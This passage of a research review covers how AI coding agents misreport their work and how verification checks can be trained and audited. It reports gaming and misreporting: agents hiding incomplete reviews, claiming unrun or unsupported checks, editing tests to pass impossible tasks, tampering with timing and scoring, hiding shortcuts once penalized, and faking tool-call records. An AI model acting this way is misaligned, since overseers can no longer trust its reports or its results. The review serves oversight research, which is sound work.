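OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But in 93.6% of the runs where OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, they hid the omission or claimed the review was complete.

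These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

### False claims in everyday programming

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents wrote about their work in real conversations with developers. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them.

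Few such claims seem to involve checks that never ran. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done, and 21 (6.2%) misstated the result of a check. In 56 cases (16.5%), the agent had made an edit or run a check, but treated it as proof of something it did not establish. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, then told the user that the real program should start normally, but it hung on the next try. However, users notice a program that hangs more easily than a test that never ran, so this sample probably understates how many reported checks never ran.

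Other evidence suggests that agents usually run the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed coding agents through 504 steps of programming work. Claude Code and Codex, the agents whose commands were readable, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and none submitted work that passed its own tests but failed the original ones. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed too much.

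Effort may explain the difference from the file reviews. An agent can run a whole set of tests with one command, so it saves little work by pretending it ran them, whereas reading 80 files takes much longer.

An agent can also run a check and then change the work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, six reports on agents built from scratch contradicted the record. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

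### Skipped steps and altered tests

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common kind of shortcut, 31% of the total, was skipping required steps or forging their results.

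DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but learned mainly by imitation after pretraining, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. This fits the idea that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, although the two models' later training differed in other ways. Shortcuts became much more common when a task was long enough to include a step whose result the agent could not check. In harder versions of the tasks, where completing them honestly took more work, every model took shortcuts more often, including the two that had taken none in the easier versions.

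Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat on tests they cannot honestly pass. They changed tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description. A model that obeyed would fail, so every pass involved cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, despite instructions not to.

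These figures come from tasks that cannot be completed honestly, and most programming tasks can be. On small, single-file problems with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The models also cheated less when they could stop and ask for human help. This option cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Agents also sometimes alter measurements when the task is possible. In 2025, the evaluation organization METR found that o3 tried to manipulate the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case, the model tampered with the timing of its own program, which made the program look faster than it was.

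### Penalizing the words

A developer might try to prevent such behavior by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident in a small training run, as Dragan and Popa report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

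The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Features associated with them became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If shortcuts also increased by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

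The penalty therefore changed what the model wrote without making it take fewer shortcuts. A grader that penalizes the sentence "I did not run the tests" could easily have the same effect, because leaving out the sentence is much easier than running the tests. This was one small run, and it concerned the model's reasoning, not its reports to users, but it is a strong reason not to treat cleaner text as evidence of better work.

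### Does a false report require intent?

An agent may write "all tests pass" because reports in its training text often end that way. It may also have lost track of what it did, especially if the work took several sessions or if it delegated some of it to other agents. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Or the agent may know that no test ran and hide the fact. The user sees the same sentence in every case, so Smyth and colleagues define a false claim by whether the report matches the agent's actions, not by the agent's intent.

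If agents were only losing track of their work, they should sometimes forget things they had done and claim too little. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports by the agents doing the building conflicted with the record, and all nine overstated what the agent had done. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure contained such an error. Losing track is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The errors could come from deception, but a habit of ending on a positive note would make them one-sided too.

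When Smyth and colleagues prohibited delegation, GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied that work was missing in nearly all their incomplete reviews, so delegation is not the whole explanation either.

A model's reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew its report was false. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini's reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception when they gave the model certain tasks it could not do. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that agents rarely expressed an intention to lie, and more often told self-serving falsehoods without expressing one. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven recent agents cheated in 57.1% of runs and often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

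A model can know that a result is invalid without wanting to deceive anyone. In Thaman's experiments, models explained their shortcuts in 72% of the cases where their reasoning was visible, often as a sensible way to save time. The Gemini run shows that a model may take a shortcut even when its reasoning mentions none.

### What execution records can establish

The software that runs an agent can log every command, its full output and every file change. A user can check this log to find out whether a test ran, without knowing what the agent intended. The log is much better evidence than the agent's own summary.

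Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims and 2.2% of the sound ones. When they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of the false or unsupported claims and 4.2% of the sound ones.

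The record has to include the version of the work that the agent tested. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version. The record should also include the check's full output. Another agent ran a code checker, kept only the lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the "Checked" line even when it finds problems.

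Altered tests are harder to recognize from a record. The models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating caught 86–89% of it on the small problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Making the original tests read-only is safer. Zhong and colleagues found that this prevented this kind of cheating while preserving honest performance, though models could still write code that merely satisfied the tests. In Thaman's experiments, a set of protections that included restricted file access and explicit verification of each step cut the share of runs with shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in the success rate.

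Even an accurate record of a test run does not show that the test could have found an error. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent trained to retry its fixes may learn "ritualistic behaviors", such as running the same test command several times to satisfy a model that judges its work.

An execution record is trustworthy only if software outside the agent's control writes and stores it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their records and tried out ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

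## Can training make checks real?

A log of an agent's commands can show that a check ran but can't improve a poor check, whereas a different training reward might. Rewarding only the final result gives a useful check and an empty one the same credit whenever the run succeeds, so several research groups have tried rewarding agents when their checks are correct.

### Rewarding the grade as well as the answer

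The simplest version has a model solve a problem and grade its own solution, and then rewards it if the grade is accurate. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, call their version RISE. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem in a batch.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. It gives a score of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 if the answer is not in the required box.
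3. Some of the solutions go back to the model in a new prompt that explains the three scores. The model writes a short critique and predicts the score.
4. The program rewards the model if its prediction matches the score from step 2.
5. A single update trains the model on both the solutions and the grades.

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 this way and, for comparison, trained the same models with the outcome reward alone. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

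| Model | Solved, outcome reward only | Solved, RISE | Own solutions graded correctly, outcome reward only | Own solutions graded correctly, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

Grading accuracy rose by 23 to 48 points, but the share of problems the models solved rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The small gain is not very surprising, because in this test the grade comes after the solution and nobody acts on it, so *r* in the net-gain formula is zero.

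### What the low baseline means

A grading accuracy of 26.8% is worse than guessing "right" or "wrong" at random. One possible reason is the format, since RISE models had practised on the exact test prompt and the other models had never seen it.

The three outcome-only models apparently managed the grading format and approved nearly every solution. A model that called every solution right would grade correctly exactly as often as it solved problems, which is 24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7% of the time for these models. Their actual grading accuracy was only three to five points higher. The two rates were also close on individual tests. The 1.5B model solved 55.3% of the problems in MATH500 and graded 54.1% of its solutions correctly, while on the much harder AIME the figures were 2.1% and 5.0%. If the grades had been random or unreadable, their accuracy would not have followed the share of right answers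 like this.

Practice with the grading format can't account for all of RISE's gain in grading accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same grading prompt but with a fixed set of solutions, taken from the finished outcome-only model. These models solved about as many problems as RISE models but graded markedly less accurately.

The opposite shortcut, grading every answer "wrong", would have scored up to 75.6% for RISE-1.5B, because the model solved 24.4% of the problems. Its actual grading score of 74.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The model did learn to tell right from wrong on MATH500, where it scored 75.9% and giving every answer the same verdict would have scored at most 54.6%. On average, however, the larger models give better evidence. Giving every answer the same verdict would have scored at most 66.5% for the 3B model and 57.1% for the 7B model, and the models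 beat those scores by 7.8 and 12.1 points. The 7B model's result is the most convincing, although its score rose the least over its baseline.

### When one verdict always pays

A grader may learn to ignore the work if it can earn a high reward without looking at it. Suppose a grader flags 70% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones, and earns a reward of 1 for each accurate verdict. The table compares its average reward with those of a grader that flags every solution and a grader that flags none.

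| Share of solutions that are right | Always "right" | Always "wrong" | The real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The real check earns the most only in the balanced case, where half the solutions are right. In general, its average reward is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, where *a* is the share of solutions that are right, *d* is the share of wrong solutions it flags, and *f* is the share of right solutions it flags. When *a* is one half, this becomes ½ + (*d* − *f*)/2. Any check that flags wrong work more often than right work then earns more than always approving or always rejecting, and it can increase its reward only by widening the gap between *d* and *f*.

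In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to judge mostly wrong solutions, and it tended to answer "False" to everything. They fixed this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a solver and a verifier together without known answers, also uses balanced samples.

The size of the rewards also matters. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a solution and a verdict on it in a single response. A right answer earned 1 with an accurate verdict and 0.5 with an inaccurate one. A wrong answer earned 0.25 if the verdict marked it wrong and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model labeled almost every answer correct. Because its answers were improving, this verdict earned more and more reward without any skill at grading. The model began to identify its errors only when improvement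 in its answers slowed.

These rewards also favour leniency. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, calling it correct gives an average reward of *q*, and calling it incorrect gives 0.5*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*). The first is larger whenever *q* is above one third, so a model maximises its average reward by calling an answer correct even when it is only 40% likely to be right. All three models still graded more accurately than RISE, at 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7%, and more accurately than they would have by always giving the same verdict.

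Rewarding reported errors too heavily causes the reverse problem, in which models report errors that don't exist. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether Python functions were correct. An answer of "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug, while "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because tests can't prove that a program is right. Before this training, the models' counterexamples worked a little over 70% of the time. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was twice the fixed reward, the models recognised correct programs about as well as before. When it was three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. The models had carried over the habit of reporting bugs from the buggy programs, even though a bug report on a correct program could never earn a reward.

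When the reward for reporting errors was too small, training tended to push models into approving everything, but rewarding valid reports still helped. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for valid refutations with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start, regardless of validity. With the reward set slightly too low, all four models rewarded for valid refutations first got worse and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68–85% of the relevant puzzles. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed. Models could increase their reward by writing better refutations, but they could not influence the lottery.

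### When the model's verdict is the reward

Most of this training needs known answers, or at least a program that can test the model's claim. Without either, a developer might use the model's own verdict as the reward for its answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that this is risky because the reward goes up if the answers get better, but also if the verdicts get more lenient. In its experiment, the model came to approve almost every response, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

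The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely. At the scale of a full training set, every self-generated reward in the work it covers eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run that used majority votes as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the rewards kept rising. A small amount of outside checking can prevent this. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems were enough, provided the researchers targeted which problems to label rather than picking them at random.

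### An earlier attempt to train correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to reward correction directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which preceded RISE. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each mathematics problem twice, without telling it whether its first answer was right. Rewarding only the second answer improved both answers but did not increase the gain from the first to the second. The model learned to get the first answer right and leave it unchanged, which earns the same reward on the training problems as correcting a wrong first answer.

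SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage trains the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus, which is the second answer's score minus the first's, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer and -2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

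A model could exploit this bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while two right answers would earn only 2. There is no sign that this happened, since the first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on the second attempt. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of a second attempt thus improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. The model had mostly learned to stop changing right answers to wrong ones, which accounts for 14.4 of those points. Correcting more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2. In programming, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers. Another Gemini model corrected 15.2% of all problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9% before training.

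### Errors that were not in the training

Kumar and colleagues also tried plain imitation, training a model on wrong answers paired with corrections. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Its mistakes had changed during training, so they no longer matched the ones in the examples.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied self-correction on two simple tasks, four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They took correct worked solutions and inserted errors, such as a missed carry, into a fifth of them. They followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then trained three small models to produce those words and the correction, but not the error.

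The models learned to correct inserted errors but largely failed to correct natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected the natural errors from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Google's Gemma recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 78% of natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of inserted ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

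The inserted errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 inserted errors for the exact point where a model had gone wrong, and at least 95% of the natural errors matched one of them digit for digit. But the two kinds occurred in different places. An error inserted at random usually lands where the model would have calculated correctly, whereas a natural error is what the model itself predicts at that point, which would also explain why it repeats the step. Fine-tuning on reasoning texts shrank the blind spot in Self-Correction Bench, but that test also used inserted errors, so the improvement may not carry over to natural ones.

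When a model learns to check work by training on natural errors, the skill carries over to some other work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen models only to grade their own solutions, half of them right and half wrong. They then had the models grade solutions by a different model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

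| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on grades helped all three models, but it helped the largest hardly more than ordinary training on solving did. If that trend continues, a much larger model might gain little from training on grades when it checks other models' work. The 7B model trained to grade also recovered more often than the others when another model had inserted mistakes into the beginning of a solution. But all of these tests were in mathematics, so they are weak evidence of whether a model trained this way would notice that it had misread a bug report.

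### Do the answers get better?

Chen and colleagues found that models trained only to grade also got better at solving. These models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% accuracy across six tests, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained to solve. The 7B model trained to grade used about a quarter as many tokens as the 7B model trained to solve.

However, the standard training in this comparison was not a strong baseline. In a majority vote over many answers on MATH500, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to grade. Better answers also don't show that checks caught errors, because the training may have improved the first attempt instead, as with the models that learned from solutions full of rechecks. Alternating between training to solve and training to grade worked best, with average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4%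 and 40.3%.

In RISE, the new skill barely changed how often the models checked their work while solving. Words such as "verify" or "recheck" appeared in 6.5% of the 7B model's solutions, compared with 5.5% after outcome training alone. Liu and colleagues do give an example of a better check, on a problem that asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The outcome-only model answered 222 and checked that it is divisible by 2 and by 3, which can't establish that it is divisible by 30. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it ends in zero and is divisible by 3. That test would have rejected 222, but 2220 was already right, so the example doesn't show the check catching an error.

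Grades improve the final answer more reliably when something acts on them. One way is to sample several solutions and give more weight to those the model approves. With four solutions per problem, this scored 0.2 points higher than a plain majority vote for RISE-3B and 1.9 points higher for RISE-7B. The separate verifier that Yang and colleagues trained added 2.5 and 1.2 points with 16 solutions per problem, but it wrote 16 critiques of each solution, or 256 per problem, and the plain vote was not given equivalent extra computation. The comparison for SCoRe was fairer because both methods had a budget of 32 solutions per problem. A plain vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while spending half of the budget on corrections raised it by 10.5.

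### Checking proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a model that writes proofs needs a grader that can assess the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called the verifier, to do this. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

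The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and justifying it with flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that assessment. The average quality rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The meta-verifier also produced those ratings, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if the flaws they describe aren't real.

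The model that wrote the proofs had the familiar weakness. Asked to assess its own proof, it tended to declare it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then had it write an assessment after every proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part is high only if the model predicts the verifier's score and gives sound reasons. If the reasons are sound, a worthless proof earns 0.24 when the model says it is worthless and nothing when the model calls it perfect. A perfect proof earns 1 with an accurate assessment and 0.76 if the model calls it worthless. Because the assessment has its own term in the sum, a favorable assessment earns nothing extra for being favorable. Leaving half-scores aside, the model does best to call a proof correct when it is more likely right than wrong, so a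 one-in-three chance is not enough.

The finished model can use its assessment of its own work to decide whether to keep revising. On difficult olympiad problems, the average quality of its proofs rose substantially when Shao and colleagues let it revise each proof up to seven times and stop once it gave the proof full marks. The proofs it rated highest were also better than its average proof. However, the verifier used to train the model also graded these proofs, and the two could easily miss the same errors.

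Human experts judged the contest results. The model fully solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. It started with a pool of 64 proofs for each problem, examined each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores reflect this whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed. But on the problems it failed to solve, the model could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

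## How can you find out whether a check works?

Researchers who train models to check their work need tasks on which a program or a grader knows what is right. A developer who wants to test an agent's existing check has to create the same situation and give it work whose correctness is already known. Such an audit has seven steps:

1. Name the errors that the check should catch.
2. Seed known faults of these kinds in some items, and mix in correct ones.
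3. Run the check and record its detection rate and false alarm rate.
4. Run the agent without the check, then with an equally long step in its place that checks nothing.
5. Spend the same computation on another attempt and compare the results.
6. Follow the flags to see whether the agent changes its work.
7. Repeat the audit after retraining the model.

### Choosing and seeding the faults

A single detection rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of error. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on code review. Each found about 70% of the security bugs, but four found none of the performance bugs, such as a database query with no limit on how much it loads. An audit should therefore report the detection rate for each kind of error separately.

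The cases that agents tend to neglect are good places to seed faults. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined tests that four models wrote for Java functions. The tests nearly always included both "true" and "false" where a function accepted either, but they included a negative number in only 23.8% of the cases where one was possible, a missing value in 34.8% and an empty one in 38.8%.

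The auditor also has to put the fault where the agent would normally check for a real one. In Tsui's experiments, models often corrected an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own reply. If an agent normally reviews its own patch, the auditor should put the fault in that patch rather than in someone else's code.

Correct items should resemble the faulty ones in everything but the fault. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by reacting to length or style. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 pairs of hardware designs, each pair containing a correct and a faulty design for the same specification. Twelve models judged the designs one at a time, without running them.

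The labels need checking too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs, but in six of them the "faulty" version was sound and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss. They also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source. Once Mahmud removed the six pairs, nine of the twelve models missed none of the bugs from that source.

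An agent that recognizes a test may check more carefully than usual. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell code with deliberately inserted bugs from unaltered code, to see whether the insertions were recognizable. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better, so a capable agent might spot alterations that a small classifier misses. Evaluators can also mix test items with ordinary tasks, give the usual instructions, and compare how long the agent spends checking each kind.

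### Are seeded faults like natural ones?

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct version, one with a real bug written by a language model, and one with a bug seeded by a program that made a single small change. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%), with almost the same false alarm rate. Mahmud suggests this is because a seeded bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right.

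Kumar, Bararia and Raj report a far larger gap. Their best reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on seeded bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests, on a scale where 1 means finding every bug without a false alarm. But the median real change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 for the seeded ones. The researchers also located the bugs automatically from the lines each fix changed, which could include reformatting. On another set of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the comments a reviewer should make, the same model scored 0.364. The size of the changes and the quality of the labels therefore probably explain much of the gap.

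Training on seeded errors can widen the gap, because a model may learn to correct only those errors. The small models that Wu and colleagues trained largely did this.

Seeded faults can also be harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and asked them to confirm that a critic model missed each bug at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to catch than a set of natural ones, but the natural set contained only bugs that a person had already caught. Any set of errors taken from bug reports has the same bias, because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

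A check's detection rate for seeded faults can overstate or understate how well it catches the agent's own errors. An auditor can address this by also testing the check on a smaller set of errors the agent made itself, found by a stronger method such as hidden tests or expert review. If the check catches a far smaller share of these, its rate for seeded faults is a poor guide to how well it works in use.

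### What a pass is worth

Suppose an auditor runs a check on 200 faulty items and 200 clean ones. The check flags 30 of the faulty items, a detection rate of 15% (95% interval about 10.7% to 20.6%). It also flags 20 of the clean ones, a false alarm rate of 10% (95% interval about 6.6% to 14.9%).

The gap between the two rates is 5 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +11.5, so the check may be no better than flagging items at random. The auditor would need about 680 items of each kind to detect a true gap of this size in four audits out of five.

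What users want to know is how often work is wrong after it passes. With *a* for the share of work that is right before the check, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

chance of error after a pass = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *a*(1 − *f*)]

The fraction is the wrong work that passes divided by all the work that passes. The table applies this to 1,000 results, 20% of which are wrong before the check.

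| | The audited check | A good check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 15% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong results that pass, out of 200 | 170 | 40 |
| Right results that pass, out of 800 | 720 | 760 |
| Chance of error after a pass | 170/890 = 19.1% | 40/800 = 5.0% |

A pass from the audited check lowers the chance of error from 20% to 19.1%. Even with the most favorable end of each interval, the chance would fall only to about 17.5%.

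Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The audited check gives the right verdict on 750 of the 1,000 results, but a check that passed everything would be right on 800. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong work.

False alarms matter as well, as four of Mahmud's reviewers show. The last two columns again assume that 20% of the work is faulty.

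| Reviewer | Faulty designs missed | Correct designs rejected | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 1.2% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.1% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 10.1% | 31% |

A design that GPT-4.1 passes is about as likely to be correct as one that Claude Haiku 5.5 passes. But GPT-4.1 rejects more than half of the correct designs, so about 70% of its rejections would be mistakes.

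A reviewer that rejects most work will reject most faulty work, even if it hasn't found the faults. Mahmud had other models judge the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections, and a person checked those marked as false. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

An auditor can also wrongly count a sound objection as a miss because it isn't about the fault planted in the test. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested whether models can check research claims against data, and gave credit only when a model identified the planted fault. In 127 of the 211 misses, the model had correctly rejected the claim on other grounds. An auditor should record both whether the verdict was right and whether the check found the planted fault.

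### Small samples and rare faults

A check that catches none of 30 seeded faults may still have a detection rate of about 10%. At that rate, it would miss all 30 with probability 0.90³⁰, or about 4%. At a rate of 5%, it would miss them all with probability 21%. As a rule of thumb, zero catches in *n* trials are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 straight misses to rule out a rate above 1%.

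Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty designs, but with a sample that small, its true miss rate could still be 2–3%. Running the check again on the same designs adds little information, because the verdicts rarely change. When Mahmud had three models judge each design five times, all five verdicts agreed in 93–94% of cases.

Human reviewers can miss a larger share of faulty items when such items are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so they make fewer correct detections and fewer false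 alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

An audit in which half the items are faulty could make a human reviewer look far more reliable than they are in ordinary work. A model that judges each item in a separate session cannot notice how common faults are. An agent that sees many items in one session might notice, so its audit should contain about the same proportion of faults as its usual work.

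### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automatically seeds faults to check a set of tests. A program makes one small change to a copy of the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails, and it survives if they all pass. The kill rate, or mutation score, is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

The repaired version of `days_in_february` returns 29 if `year % 400 == 0` or if the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100. Suppose it has two tests, which require 28 days for 2023 and 29 for 2024.

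| Change to the function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `return 29` becomes `return 30` | Killed | The 2024 test requires 29 |
| `400` becomes `401` | Survives | No test covers a year such as 2000 |
| `year % 400 == 0` becomes `year % 400 <= 0` | Survives | The remainder is never negative, so nothing changes |
| `400` becomes `0` | Killed | Every call crashes, because the program divides by zero |

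The change to `401` exposes a gap that a test for the year 2000 would close. The change to `<= 0` produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it. Equivalent mutants make a good set of tests look worse than it is. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that they make up between 4% and 39% of mutants.

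Surviving mutants can contain real bugs, though, so they are worth inspecting before being dismissed as equivalent. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write mutants designed to pass a given set of tests. Of the 65 that also survived a larger, hidden set, 9 were equivalent and 49 contained serious bugs in unusual cases.

The mutant with `0` crashes, and a crash makes any test fail, so a test that called the function and asserted nothing would also kill it. This is the opposite problem, because tests that check no result can raise the kill rate.

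Leith points out that there is no established scale for kill rates either. One test in Extractor killed 57% of the mutants in the code change it came with. It was supposed to check how a function handled both lowercase and uppercase words, but it checked only the uppercase ones. Nearly all of the mutants were in the surrounding code, so the missing lowercase check hardly affected the rate.

A low kill rate is still useful for finding weak tests. Leith found a real defect in five of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest rates and in none of the 25 with the highest. The clearest way to prove a defect is to remove the code that a test is meant to check and see whether the test still passes. Leith did this with a test that was supposed to show that an exact match for a file's path takes priority over a partial match. The test still passed, because its data contained only one file and the rule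 for partial matches found it too.

### Oracle Strength

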